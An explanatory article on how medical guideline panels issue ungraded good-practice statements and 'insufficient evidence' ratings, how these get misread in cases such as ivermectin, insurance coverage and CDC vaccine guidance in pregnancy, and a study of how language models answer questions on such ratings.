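One guideline panel may recommend a service that another does not. The panels may have judged the evidence differently, valued the outcomes differently, or required different amounts of proof before recommending it.

Andrews and colleagues describe two panels that worked on the same set of guidelines but disagreed about values. Both used a single trial that compared aspirin with clopidogrel, a more expensive drug, in patients with diseased arteries. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel because it placed a high value on a small reduction in strokes and a low value on saving money. The panel on leg artery disease recommended aspirin because it placed a high value on avoiding heavy spending for a small benefit. Andrews and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate because each panel stated the values behind its choice.

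Experts can disagree about both values and evidence on a single topic. In every 1,000 patients at moderate risk who have surgery on parts of the body other than the heart, beta-blockers, which slow the heart, prevent about 15 heart attacks but cause about 5 strokes. If these were the only effects, the drugs would do more good than harm only if a stroke were less than three times as bad as a heart attack, and experts can disagree about that. Some experts also dispute the figures, arguing that lower doses started well before surgery could avoid the extra strokes. A new trial could settle the disagreement about doses, but not the one about how bad a stroke is compared with a heart attack.

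In 2023 the Task Force recommended screening adults for anxiety, with a B grade, reasoning that the questionnaires are accurate and that treatment works. It had reasoned similarly about HIV, where no randomised trial had tested whether screening improves patients' health. But for anxiety, two randomised trials in primary care, with 918 patients in total, had tested screening directly and found no benefit. Ebell and Lin object that the Task Force let indirect evidence outweigh those trials. Both advise the American Academy of Family Physicians and once worked with the Task Force, Ebell as a member and Lin on the staff of the agency that supports it.

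The US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening for drug use in 2020, although most of the evidence that treatment works came from people who had sought help. People identified by a screening questionnaire may be less ready for treatment, so it may help them less. A panel that considered this difference important could accept every study the Task Force used and still call the evidence insufficient.

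Skin examination is a milder case. The Task Force has issued an I statement. The American Academy of Dermatology promotes free screening events but, as far as the Task Force found, does not formally recommend the examination. These positions are compatible. A dermatologist could agree that nobody has shown that routine examinations save lives, yet make the value judgement that a chance of catching melanoma early is worth some unnecessary biopsies. The same dermatologist might also set a lower threshold for action, requiring less proof for a voluntary event than the Task Force requires before advising every primary care doctor in the country.

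A reader cannot tell from the Academy's encouragement alone which of these explanations is correct, or whether the Academy reads the studies more favourably than the Task Force does. A chatbot asked about the difference could report both positions, but it would have no basis for telling the patient that the Task Force overlooked proof the dermatologists have.

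## What is an ungraded good-practice statement?

A good-practice statement is GRADE's term for advice that a panel leaves ungraded because it thinks the benefit is plain. For example, one panel advised doctors to tell patients considering opioids for chronic non-cancer pain about other treatments. Like an I statement, a good-practice statement has no ordinary grade, but it does tell the doctor what to do.

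*Guideline panels should seldom make good practice statements* (Guyatt, Alonso-Coello et al., 2016), part of GRADE's official guidance, defines a good-practice statement as a recommendation that a panel considers important but that is unsuitable for a formal rating of the evidence. One of its examples concerns congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited disorder that doctors treat with steroid hormones called glucocorticoids. A guideline recommended monitoring patients for signs of glucocorticoid excess. No trial or observational study has compared monitoring with no monitoring. But a panel could collect reports of the harm that the excess causes, studies of how well the signs reveal it, and studies of treatments that correct it. Together, these would make a strong case for monitoring, but collecting them would take a lot of time and probably change nobody's mind.

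A panel that looks only for direct comparisons will find none, so it may rate the evidence as very low while still making a strong recommendation. Guyatt and colleagues argue that in such cases the rating is the mistake, because indirect evidence can be of high quality. This accounts for some of the strong recommendations made on weak evidence. Reviewers classified 29 of the 160 such recommendations (18%) in World Health Organization guidelines as good-practice statements, and 43 of the 121 (36%) in Endocrine Society guidelines.

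### The five criteria

Guyatt and colleagues suggest a quick test for recognising a good-practice statement, which is to ask whether the alternative would be absurd or unethical. It would be absurd, for instance, to keep patients unaware of alternatives to opioids. Before issuing the statement, however, the panel should answer five questions:

1. Is the statement clear and actionable? It should specify the patients and the action. In the adrenal example, the accompanying text should also give the frequency of monitoring and explain what to do about signs of excess.
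2. Is the message necessary? Without it, some clinicians might fail to act. If no specialist would neglect the monitoring, the panel has no need to recommend it.
3. Would following the advice do much more good than harm, including any later consequences? Monitoring that required several extra visits or an expensive test might not.
4. Would collecting and summarising the evidence be a poor use of the panel's time?
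5. Has the panel written a clear rationale that connects the indirect evidence to the advice?

The first question applies to every recommendation, and the other four apply only to good-practice statements. The panel should document its answers and present the statement under a separate heading, preferably with the word "ungraded", so that readers do not mistake it for a graded recommendation.

In *GRADE Good Practice Statements*, Norris (2024) objects that the third and fourth criteria are subjective, because a panel has to be confident of a large net benefit without having formally reviewed the evidence for it. She argues that the quick test is also subjective, because what seems laughable depends on context and culture. Guyatt and colleagues accept that the judgement is subjective, and want panels to write down their rationale so that others can challenge it.

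### How ungraded advice differs from no recommendation

| | Good-practice statement | I statement |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's view of net benefit | Large and plain | Unknown |
| Formal review of the evidence | Judged unnecessary | Completed |
| Reason for the missing grade | The panel considers the question settled | The review could not settle the question |
| Direction | Take the stated action | None for or against |

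A missing link in the chain of evidence can lead the Task Force to issue an I statement, whereas a panel should issue a good-practice statement only if it is confident in every link.

A reader therefore cannot tell from a missing grade whether the panel gave firm advice or none. The *ARDS Clinical Practice Guideline 2021*, which covers acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, allowed for both. Its panel marked good-practice statements as "recommended" and the quality of their evidence as "ungraded", and required 90% agreement to issue one. When the evidence was insufficient and a good-practice statement did not apply, the panel could instead write an "In our practice statement", which describes current care and is not a recommendation.

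Suppose a program copies only the evidence rating from each entry in a collection of guidelines. Neither a good-practice statement nor an I statement has a rating of "high", "moderate" or "low". If the developer treats a missing rating as "no recommendation", the program will drop the advice to tell patients about alternatives to opioids. If the developer treats it as "too obvious to grade", the program will advise doctors to examine every adult's skin for cancer, which the Task Force has recommended neither for nor against.

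Treating ungraded advice as weak would also be a mistake. *Best Practice Guideline Development Methods*, which describes the methods of the Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario, says that good-practice statements should be interpreted as strong recommendations. However, Norris reports that little is known about how guideline panels or guideline users view these statements compared with strong recommendations.

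### A sound statement and a doubtful one

The advice about opioids meets the criteria well. But Guyatt and colleagues reject, as a good-practice statement, the advice that women with severe high blood pressure during pregnancy should receive drugs to lower it.

| Criterion | Tell patients considering opioids for chronic non-cancer pain about alternatives | Give blood pressure drugs to pregnant women with severe hypertension |
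|---|---|---|
| Clear and actionable | Yes, though it does not list the alternatives | Yes, though it does not name the drugs |
| Necessary | Yes; regulators found that some clinicians do not do this | Only if some women would otherwise go untreated |
| Large net benefit | Yes; opioids can cause serious harm, including death, and the conversation carries little risk | Uncertain, if the panel's own rating of the evidence is right |
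| Review would waste time | Probably; it would have to cover many different treatments | No; the evidence from people who are not pregnant is easy to find and summarise |
| Clear rationale | Yes; many patients may not know about options such as behavioural treatment | Incomplete; the panel must explain why that evidence applies to shorter treatment in pregnancy |

The panel had issued the advice on hypertension as a strong recommendation based on very low-quality evidence. Guyatt and colleagues argue that if the panel was that uncertain, it should have made a weak recommendation, and if it was confident, it should have reviewed the evidence and rated it higher. Either way, the recommendation needed a formal grade.

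A statement that fails the criteria can still be good advice. Severe hypertension in pregnancy does need prompt medical attention. The objection is to how the panel justified and labelled its advice on treating it.

### What "always" and "never" leave out

Rewriting either statement as an absolute rule changes what a doctor may do. For example, "Always discuss other treatments before prescribing an opioid" omits the words "chronic" and "non-cancer" from the original. It would therefore apply even to someone with a badly broken leg or someone dying of cancer, for whom the discussion could delay pain relief. The doctor would also have to repeat the discussion with a patient who has already tried the alternatives.

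"Never prescribe an opioid until other treatments have failed" is a bigger change. The original requires the doctor to tell the patient about the alternatives, but the patient may still choose an opioid. The reworded version requires other treatments to fail first, so a patient who cannot safely take the other drugs, or who has no access to behavioural treatment, might get nothing.

A developer could write this stricter rule in good faith. Guyatt and colleagues write in their suggested rationale for the statement that clinicians and patients should "explore all effective and less toxic interventions" before trying an opioid. They may mean only that doctor and patient should discuss the options, but a developer could take "explore" to mean that the patient must try each one.

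"Always give blood pressure drugs to pregnant women with severe hypertension" doesn't specify which drug to give, so it would permit an ACE inhibitor, even though GRADE's guidance cites avoiding these drugs in pregnancy as an example of a justified strong recommendation. It also makes no exception for a single mistaken blood pressure reading or for a woman who understands the risks and declines treatment. Norris points out that the duty to benefit a patient can conflict with respect for autonomy when a competent patient refuses.

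A developer who saw only the "very low" rating might make the opposite mistake and write "never give blood pressure drugs in pregnancy without evidence from trials in pregnant women". This rule would turn the panel's uncertainty about the size of the benefit into a ban on treatment, even for women whose blood pressure is dangerously high.

Absolute wording distorts a statement less when the statement rests on an ethical principle. Guyatt and colleagues cite a World Health Organization statement that health services should be available and acceptable to sex workers, without stigma or discrimination. Rewording this as "Never discriminate against sex workers" keeps most of the meaning, because no patient's medical circumstances would justify an exception.

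The latest *GRADE Guidance* (Dewidar, Akl and colleagues, 2026) separates statements of this kind from clinical ones. It sorts good-practice statements into three categories, according to whether they rest mainly on ethics and human rights, on basic principles and routines of care, or on well-established science. Knowing the category would give a developer some idea of which statements are likely to need clinical exceptions, but the exceptions themselves would still have to come from the guideline's text or a clinician.

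### What audits have found

In the largest audit, *Which actionable statements qualify as good practice statements In Covid-19 guidelines?* (2022), Dewidar, Lotfi and colleagues examined 3,726 pieces of advice in 253 COVID-19 guidelines. They classified 2,375 (64%) as good-practice statements, but the guidelines' developers had labelled only 27 of these that way. Two researchers judged each statement independently, and an expert in guideline development checked their work.

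Few guidelines gave explicit support for the statements on every criterion:

| Criterion | Share of the 2,375 statements that explicitly met it |
|---|---|
| Clear and actionable | 85% |
| Necessary for health care practice | 59% |
| Clear chain of indirect evidence | 39% |
| Large net benefit | 24% |
| Review would be a poor use of time | 13% |
| All five | 7.3% |

The result is very different if reasons that the guidelines left implicit also count. On that basis, 94% of the 2,348 unlabelled statements met the four criteria specific to good-practice statements, as did 23 of the 27 labelled ones (85%). The paper's abstract gives five failures among the labelled statements instead of four.

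The 94% is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers classified advice as a good-practice statement only if they expected a large net benefit and judged the alternative illogical or unethical. They then assessed the same statements for large net benefit, and could answer "probably yes" if they themselves believed there was one, so a high pass rate was likely. The 7.3% is more informative about what a reader or a program can find in the published guidelines. Developers seldom gave all their reasons, but advice without full reasons was not necessarily wrong.

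The audited guidelines may also not be typical of medical guidelines in general. The World Health Organization published 128 of the 200 guidelines that contained good-practice statements. Infection control was the most common topic, with 940 statements, compared with 126 on treatment and rehabilitation. Dewidar and colleagues suggest that the pandemic's urgency and the lack of direct evidence may explain why there were so many statements.

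Norris would probably dispute the count. She argues that advice issued early in the pandemic was properly called a recommendation, because it drew on the research available at the time, including studies of related viruses. If she is right, panels should have rated the certainty of that evidence, even if it was low.

She also describes panels that commission a review, find too little evidence for the strong recommendation they want to make, and then issue the advice as a good-practice statement, which needs no rating. Norris attributes this to preconceived opinions or bias, but gives no figures on how often it happens. The COVID-19 audit can't show this either, because it assessed what the guidelines reported, not why their panels left advice ungraded.

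In the findings from the World Health Organization and the Endocrine Society, panels made the reverse error of giving a low rating to advice that GRADE would have left ungraded. Counting ungraded statements would miss these cases, just as counting strong recommendations based on weak evidence would miss panels that avoided giving a rating.

### How freely should panels use them?

A blog post by the GRADE Working Group (2019) gives two reasons for using ungraded good-practice statements sparingly. If a panel has not reviewed the evidence, nobody can be sure that the benefit is as obvious as it seems, and if the benefit is obvious, the statement is probably unnecessary and may distract from the rest of the guideline. Some members of the group were so worried about misuse that they thought GRADE should give no guidance on these statements.

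Guyatt and colleagues gave guidance on these statements because panels would make them anyway and because some have a legitimate purpose. The regulators who asked one panel for the advice about opioids knew it was obvious, but they wanted a statement from a respected panel to cite when clinicians failed to follow it. This partly resolves the dilemma, since advice can be obvious to experts and still be neglected in practice. But experts may be wrong about what is obvious, which is why the written rationale matters.

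Good-practice statements also save effort, because a panel that spent months proving that patients should know their options would have less time for questions on which the evidence could change its advice. Pablo Alonso, who helped write both the 2016 guidance and the 2026 update, says the aim is to use the statements only when they are justified, not to restrict them. His remark appears in *New Criteria Established to Distinguish Good Practice Statements and Evidence-Based Recommendations*, an announcement from his research institute, IR Sant Pau.

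Norris would replace the category because it combines advice with very different foundations. She proposes five types of statement: recommendations based on systematic reviews, advice based on scientific fundamentals such as the chemistry of a drug, guidance on how to carry out a recommendation, ethical principles, and professional norms. If a question calls for a systematic review, the panel would have to issue a recommendation with a rating even if the review found almost nothing, so it could not relabel its advice after a disappointing review. Norris developed the scheme by applying it to World Health Organization guidelines, and says it still needs testing with the people who write and use guidelines.

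## How do people and institutions misread these statements?

People also misread no-recommendation statements. In January 2021, campaigners presented a neutral statement about a COVID-19 treatment as an official endorsement of its use. Other readers take insufficient evidence as a reason to refuse, and American law makes that mistake easy by tying insurance coverage to the Task Force's grades. In 2025, doctors, pharmacists and insurers had to work out what the US government meant by "No Guidance" in its vaccine schedule.

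### Ivermectin: neutrality as permission

Ivermectin is a drug for parasitic worm infections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for two of these, but not for any viral infection. During the pandemic, researchers found that it stopped the COVID-19 virus from multiplying in cell cultures, and some doctors began to promote it as a treatment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, ran a panel that wrote COVID-19 treatment guidelines. According to The Hospitalist's *Controversy flares over ivermectin*, NIH recommended against ivermectin in August 2020.

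Ivermectin's leading advocates included the Front Line COVID-19 Critical Care Alliance (FLCCC), a group of doctors whose president, Pierre Kory, promoted the drug before a Senate committee in December 2020. Kory and his colleagues presented their evidence to the NIH panel on 6 January 2021, and eight days later the panel changed its position. *The COVID-19 Treatment Guidelines Panel's Statement on the Use of Ivermectin* (NIH, 2021) reported "insufficient data to recommend either for or against the use of ivermectin" for COVID-19.

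The panel had studies, but their results conflicted. Some reported faster recovery or fewer deaths among patients who took ivermectin, while others found no benefit or a worsening of the disease. Most of the trials were small. Doses varied, many patients also took other drugs, and in some trials both patients and investigators knew who was receiving ivermectin. The panel also cited estimates that people would need up to 100 times the approved dose to reach the blood levels that worked in cell cultures. It asked for larger and better trials.

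On the same day, the FLCCC Alliance announced in a press release, *NIH Revises Treatment Guidelines for Ivermectin for the Treatment of COVID-19* (2021), that NIH had "upgraded their recommendation on ivermectin, making it an option for use in COVID-19". The FLCCC added that doctors should now feel more open to prescribing the drug. The next day, the trade magazine Healthcare Purchasing News repeated the claim, attributing it to the FLCCC, in *FLCCC Alliance addresses NIH's revised ivermectin treatment guidelines for COVID-19* (2021). A post on Health Rising's patient forum went further in its title, *US National Institute of Health now allows Ivermectin to treat Covid-19 patients*.

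The FLCCC was right that a doctor who had avoided ivermectin only because the panel advised against it no longer had that reason. But the panel had not given permission in January 2021, because it had never had the power to forbid the drug, even in August 2020. Two weeks later, NIH director Francis Collins wrote to Senator Ron Johnson that the panel's recommendations "should not be considered mandates" and that the choice of treatment lay with the patient and the provider (NIH, 2021).

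"Upgraded" is misleading for the same reason that it is wrong to rank an I statement below a D. A neutral statement means that the panel could not tell whether to recommend for or against ivermectin, not that its position was halfway between the two. "Option" also doesn't fit the panel's own vocabulary. ACCP's *NIH Panel Issues April 29 Update to COVID-19 Treatment Guidelines* (2022) reports that until April 2022 the panel used "optional" for recommendations with a strength rating of C, the weakest it could give. The panel then changed the word to "weak". It could have made an optional recommendation for ivermectin, but it made no recommendation.

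The press release also pointed out that monoclonal antibodies and convalescent plasma (blood plasma from recovered patients) had the same neutral rating and that doctors used both widely. But treatments with the same neutral rating can have different evidence behind them. Collins noted in his letter that the FDA had authorised certain antibodies for emergency use in high-risk outpatients. Ivermectin had no such authorisation. Doctors' wide use of the other treatments was not evidence that ivermectin worked.

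Critics of the drug sometimes shortened the statement the opposite way, by leaving out "or against". An article in Science-Based Medicine about nine lawsuits involving ivermectin reported, accurately but incompletely, that the NIH panel had found insufficient evidence to recommend its use. It then reported that the drug's own manufacturer recommended against using it for COVID-19, so a reader could easily assume that the panel had too.

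In April 2022, NIH's *COVID-19 Treatment Guidelines* (2022) recommended against ivermectin except in clinical trials, after two large randomised trials found no clinical benefit in patients with mild to moderate disease. A later bulletin, NIH's *New Version of the COVID-19 Treatment Guidelines Published*, reported three more large trials with the same result and repeated the advice without mentioning an exception for clinical trials. ACCP's *NIH Releases Final Version of COVID-19 Treatment Guidelines* (2024) announced the final update to the guidelines on 1 March 2024.

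These trials do not show that the panel should have recommended against ivermectin in January 2021. The panel did not yet have their results, and large trials had found that some other drugs worked and others did not. Collins's letter described how one trial led the panel to recommend dexamethasone, a steroid, for severely ill hospital patients, while others showed that hydroxychloroquine did not work.

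A doctor who declined to prescribe ivermectin outside a trial in 2021 was being reasonably cautious, because the studies were poor and the dose that worked in the laboratory was far above what people normally take. But the doctor would have been wrong to tell a patient that the NIH panel advised against the drug. The doctor could accurately have said, "I don't think the evidence is good enough, and the NIH panel has not been able to recommend for or against it."

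### Insurance: "not required" and "not covered"

Americans may know the Task Force's grades best from their insurance. The Affordable Care Act requires most private health plans to cover services with an A or B grade at no charge to the patient. The requirement excludes services with a C or D grade or an I statement, so it groups services whose net benefit is unknown with services the Task Force discourages. I statements made up about two-thirds of the Task Force's conclusions outside the A and B grades, by Johnson and Gaissmaier's count.

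Public insurance programmes use the grades differently, as the Congressional Research Service explains:

| Type of insurance | With an A or B grade | With an I statement |
|---|---|---|
| Most private plans | The plan must cover the service at no charge | The grade creates no duty to cover it; the plan may still do so |
| Medicare, when the government considers adding a preventive service | The health secretary may add the service if it meets other criteria | The secretary cannot add the service by this route |
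| Medicaid | Some enrollees are entitled to the service at no charge; other coverage varies by state | The grade creates no such entitlement; coverage varies by state |

Suppose the healthy 45-year-old who asked about a vitamin D test has private insurance and wants to know who will pay. The I statement means that the Task Force's grade does not legally oblige the plan to provide the test free of charge. The plan could still pay for all of it, pay for part of it or refuse, so telling the patient "your insurance does not cover it" would be a guess. To find out, the patient has to check the plan's terms or ask the insurer.

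An insurer may also pay only for services with a demonstrated benefit. It could reasonably cite an I statement when it denies a claim, because the Task Force has found that the net benefit has not been established. But the denial would follow from the insurer's policy, because an I statement is not a recommendation against the test. Another insurer with a different policy could read the same I statement and pay.

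The denial would be harder to defend if the patient had symptoms, because the I statement does not apply to diagnostic tests.

Insufficient evidence most clearly leads to a "no" in Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older people. The health secretary can add preventive services only if they have an A or B grade, so an I statement blocks that route. Medicare may still cover the service, because Congress can require coverage by statute.

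The Task Force does not decide who pays. The Congressional Research Service reports that the panel's policy is not to make recommendations for the purpose of creating coverage requirements, which other agencies oversee. A receptionist who tells a patient "the experts advise against this test, so insurance won't pay" mistakes insufficient evidence for advice against the test and wrongly treats the panel's statement as a coverage decision. The receptionist could sensibly and accurately warn the patient that the test might not be free and suggest asking about the price first.

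### "No Guidance" on COVID-19 vaccination in pregnancy

Vaccine coverage depends on a different panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The American College of Physicians notes that ACIP's published recommendations determine which vaccines plans must cover under the Affordable Care Act. Changing the wording of the vaccine schedule can therefore affect what a patient pays as well as what a doctor advises.

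The CDC used to recommend routine COVID-19 vaccination for everyone aged six months and older. In May 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the vaccine "has been removed from the CDC recommended immunization schedule" for healthy children and healthy pregnant women, Pharmacy Times reported in *CDC to End COVID-19 Vaccine Recommendation*. The adult schedule's entry for pregnancy then became "No Guidance/Not Applicable".

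CDC's *Recommended Adult Immunization Schedule* (2025) uses the single label "No guidance/Not applicable" for two different situations. Either the CDC has no advice to give, or the question does not arise, for instance because a vaccine is meant for people of another age. Pregnant women can catch COVID-19 and can receive the vaccine, so "not applicable" makes little sense for them. "No guidance" is closer to a no-recommendation statement, but it lacks the account of the evidence that accompanies an I statement. A reader could not tell from the label whether the CDC had found the studies inadequate, had concluded that the vaccine did too little good, or had withdrawn its earlier advice.

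Professional organisations generally took the change as a withdrawal of the recommendation. The American Pharmacists Association (APhA) described it that way and did not endorse the schedule. It cited studies showing that pregnant women are more likely than other people to become severely ill from COVID-19. Thirty health organisations expressed concern about the policy "to no longer recommend COVID-19 vaccination during pregnancy" in an open letter reported by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ, and asked insurers to keep paying for the vaccine.

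These descriptions were accurate, since the government had recommended the vaccine and then stopped. But people repeating "no longer recommends" can easily turn it into "recommends against," which would be new advice to avoid the vaccine. A pregnant woman who heard only the second version might conclude that the CDC had found the vaccine dangerous, which "No Guidance" does not imply.

Later in 2025 the CDC changed the entry to "shared clinical decision-making", according to *CDC expands access to COVID-19 shots for pregnant women*, a notice from AONL, an organisation of nurse leaders. This means the patient and a clinician decide together. The CDC's key lists it as a form of recommendation ("Recommended vaccination based on shared clinical decision-making"), but not everyone counts it as one. North Dakota State University told readers in a handout (NDSU, 2025) that the CDC "no longer recommends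 vaccination for pregnant women". The same entry said the vaccine was available through shared decision-making, but someone who stopped after the first sentence would have missed that.

In March 2026 a federal judge suspended Kennedy's appointments to ACIP and all the votes its new members had taken. The organisations that brought the case announced the ruling in the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026), and said it also overturned the May 2025 directive on COVID-19 vaccines. The ruling was a preliminary injunction, so the case was still undecided.

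The schedule was still hard to interpret after the ruling. A former CDC vaccine official told Reuters that one could argue either way about whether the government still recommended COVID-19 vaccines (Newsmax, *Vaccines in Limbo After Court Halts Advisory Panel*, April 2026). The vaccines were on the schedule, but the earlier recommendations were for the 2025–26 version.

Two news reports from 11 June 2026 differed on which vaccines the CDC recommended in pregnancy. HealthDay reported in *New Vaccine Schedule Released By American College of Obstetricians & Gynecologists* (2026) that the CDC's online schedule recommended the COVID-19 vaccine for pregnant women. PhillyVoice reported in *Leading OB-GYN group breaks with CDC's vaccine schedule* (2026) that the CDC recommended only two vaccines in pregnancy, one against RSV (a respiratory virus) and one against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping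 cough. HealthDay may have counted shared decision-making as a recommendation while PhillyVoice did not. The two outlets may also have disagreed about the effect of the court's ruling.

Both were reporting on a new schedule from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, the main professional body for doctors who care for pregnant women. The College advises COVID-19 vaccination at any stage of pregnancy, and 13 other organisations endorsed its schedule. So a patient could get a clear answer from her doctor's professional body while the federal answer was in doubt.

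### What insurers and pharmacies did

Despite the uncertainty, AHIP, the insurers' trade association, pledged that its members would cover until the end of 2026 every vaccine that ACIP had recommended as of 1 September 2025. Newsmax also quoted an industry source who said that health plans would keep consulting guidelines from medical societies, including the obstetricians' College. "Not required" therefore does not mean "not covered", because insurers can promise to pay even when it is unclear whether the law requires them to.

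The pledge left some doubt about whether insurers would cover COVID-19 vaccination for healthy pregnant women. Its cut-off date came more than three months after Kennedy's announcement, when the schedule had already changed. If the pledge followed the schedule, an insurer might argue that it did not include these vaccinations. If it followed ACIP's own advice, an insurer had more reason to pay, because Kennedy, not the committee, had made the May change. Patients had good reason to ask their insurer about coverage before the appointment.

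By autumn 2026, coverage looked more likely. In KSL's *Respiratory virus season has arrived. Flu, COVID-19 and RSV vaccines are available*, the president of the American Academy of Family Physicians said insurers had indicated they would cover that season's respiratory virus vaccines. This was a general assurance, and individual plans could still have their own conditions.

Pharmacies had to consider state rules as well as federal advice. In September, CVS Health's *Updated COVID-19 Vaccines Available at CVS Pharmacy and MinuteClinic Across the U.S* (2026) announced that its pharmacies were accepting walk-in patients and that most insurance plans would pay in full. But eligibility depended on state regulations, and the company was monitoring the requirements in Arizona, Louisiana and Oregon. If a pharmacist checks those requirements before vaccinating a pregnant woman, it would be a mistake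 to tell the woman that the pharmacist checked because the vaccine was unsafe, when the reason was legal.

The federal position was still unsettled at the start of October 2026. *Who Recommends COVID-19 Vaccines Without ACIP?* (McCrear and Goad, 2026) reported that ACIP was not functioning. *Guidelines on COVID-19 vaccines for this respiratory season* (2026), a notice from the community pharmacists' association NCPA, reported that the CDC had said the COVID-19 recommendations in its July 2025 schedule remained in effect for the 2026–27 season. That schedule dates from after Kennedy's directive, but the organisations that sued say the court has overturned the directive, so it is unclear whether "No Guidance" is again the CDC's position on pregnancy.

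PBS News' *Top U.S. doctors offer updated flu and COVID vaccine recommendations* (2026) reports that several medical societies jointly issued their own advice on the two vaccines in September, saying they hoped to ease the confusion. Clinicians can pass on that advice with confidence as long as they make clear that it comes from the societies and not from the CDC, whose own position is unclear.

### How selective should a doctor be?

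Each of these cases became public because someone had a stake in promoting a drug, paying for care or changing vaccine policy. The cases show that people misread missing recommendations in both directions, but they don't show how often a doctor or patient misreads an ordinary I statement, such as the one on vitamin D. A doctor's decision is weak evidence of how that doctor read the statement. A doctor who never offers a vitamin D test may believe that the Task Force advises against it, or may understand the I statement correctly and prefer to spend the time on something else.

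Some clinicians take working rules from summaries in medical journals. *These USPSTF recommendations should be on your radar* correctly explains that an I statement is not a recommendation against a service. It then advises clinicians short of time to provide services with an A or B grade, avoid those with a D, and be "very selective" about who receives those with a C grade or an I statement.

This rule is a reasonable way to ration time in a short appointment, but it treats C grades and I statements alike. A doctor has much less to go on when selecting patients for a service with an I statement, because nobody knows whether the service would help even those at higher risk.

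A doctor who has no time to raise vitamin D testing with every healthy adult can still explain the evidence to a patient who asks. A clinic that rewrote "be very selective" as "do not discuss" would turn advice about priorities into a refusal.

The same article acknowledges that by waiting for good evidence, the Task Force can lag behind other guideline bodies on commonly used services. The delay does harm if a service later proves effective, but helps if the service proves useless or harmful. Waiting turned out to be wise for ivermectin, but nobody could have known that from the neutral statement alone, and the next treatment with the same rating may turn out differently.

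## How do language models answer when the official rating is insufficient evidence?

Language models' answers match the Task Force's position less often when it is an I statement than when it is any of the four letter grades. Johnson and Gaissmaier asked 35 models a question about each of the 142 recommendations. In 2025, the answers matched the official position in 28.33% of tests on I statements, compared with 55.11% of all tests. In 2026, with a smaller and mostly newer set of models, the figures were 40.68% and 67.71%.

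These figures are concordance rates, the share of a model's answers judged to match the official recommendation. They do not show what was wrong with the other answers. A model can miss an I statement by endorsing the service, advising against it, or discussing it without mentioning that the evidence is insufficient.

### How the test worked

Johnson and Gaissmaier tested models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. They ran 28 models in late spring and early summer of 2025 and 10 a year later, including three from the first round. Earlier studies had mostly tested only ChatGPT, on a few topics.

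OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a question for each recommendation, based on its topic and population. For example, a 70-year-old man who has smoked might ask whether he should be screened for an aortic aneurysm. Each question therefore contained the details needed to tell which recommendation applied. Johnson and Gaissmaier then added a disclaimer in which the user asked for "non-binding, hypothetical advice" and promised to make the final decision alone. They collected 3,976 answers in 2025 and 1,420 in 2026.

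Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged whether each answer matched the Task Force's recommendation. It judged every answer twice, and the main results include only the answers that received the same verdict both times (3,756 in 2025 and 1,375 in 2026).

### Concordance by grade

| Grade | Recommendations | Concordance in 2025 | Concordance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 84.76% | 93.28% |
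| B | 40 | 72.93% | 83.85% |
| C | 8 | 91.82% | 94.94% |
| D | 22 | 61.71% | 82.71% |
| I | 58 | 28.33% | 40.68% |

I statements are the most common rating and the one that models match least often, so they account for most of the mismatches. Their share was roughly two-thirds in 2025 and three-quarters in 2026, estimated by weighting each grade's rate by its number of recommendations. On the other four grades together, concordance was about 74% in 2025 and 86% in 2026.

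The improvement seems to come from the newer models rather than a change in the test, because the three models tested in both years scored almost the same each time. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 59.42% to 60.43% overall. Between the two years, concordance rose by 21 percentage points on D grades but by only 12 on I statements.

Individual models also varied widely around these averages. In 2025 overall concordance ranged from 45.19% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 66.92% for a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 2026 it ranged from 50.36% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 87.77% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The judge found only 17 mismatches among the 139 Claude Opus 4.8 answers on which the judge's verdicts agreed. Even if all 17 had concerned I statements, the model would have matched at least 69% of them, far above the average of 40.68%.

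Differences in topic may explain some of the gap between grades. Concordance was low on recommendations for children (22.08% in 2025 and 36.47% in 2026) and on those classified as "miscellaneous" (1.56% and 13.24%). If I statements are especially common in these groups, the low concordance could be due to the topic, the rating or both. But the rating cannot be the whole explanation. In 2025, the models matched the Task Force in only 1 of 112 tests on recommendations that combined counselling, medication and screening, far below their average on I statements.

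The rankings by topic are also based on very few recommendations. Perinatal care ranked first in both years, but it had only 28 tests across 28 models in one year and 10 tests across 10 models in the other, which suggests that the category contained a single recommendation each year.

### Why caution fits a C grade better than an I statement

Models did best on C grades, even though these call for the most individual judgement. Johnson and Gaissmaier attribute this result to the cautious answers that models usually give. A typical answer describes some benefits, says that the decision depends on the user's circumstances and suggests talking to a doctor. The Task Force gives much the same advice when it issues a C. A model that answered every question this way would match most C grades without having any information about them.

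In one example, a pregnant user asked about counselling to support breastfeeding, which has a B grade. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, listed the benefits, then called the decision personal and said it might depend on her goals, experience and time. The judge counted this as a match because the answer favoured counselling. But the Task Force recommends that clinicians offer the counselling, and the answer reads more like advice about an optional service.

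Claude Opus 4.8 answered a question about syphilis screening in pregnancy more directly. It began with "Yes", reported the Task Force's A grade and explained that treatment greatly reduces the risk to the baby. It also suggested talking to the obstetric provider, but mainly about how to carry out the screening and interpret the results, so this advice did not weaken the recommendation.

The cautious answer leaves out the Task Force's main point in an I statement, which is that nobody knows whether the service does more good than harm. Suppose a 70-year-old woman who used to smoke asks a chatbot about a scan for an aortic aneurysm, and it tells her that the choice depends on her health and preferences and that her doctor can help. Every part of that is reasonable, but she could easily assume that her doctor knows whether the scan does more good than harm for women like her and only needs to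 apply that knowledge to her case. The same answer would fairly summarize the C grade for a man of her age who has never smoked.

### What took the place of "insufficient evidence"?

To find out why answers differed from the official advice, Johnson and Gaissmaier had GPT-4.1 mini sort them into four categories:

- recommends the service;
- recommends against the service;
- equivocates, or encourages the user to seek more information or a consultation;
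- states that there is too little information or evidence to make a recommendation.

The classifier put 3,824 of 3,902 answers (98%) in the equivocation category in 2025, and 1,147 of 1,354 (85%) in 2026. These totals exclude answers that it classified differently on its two attempts.

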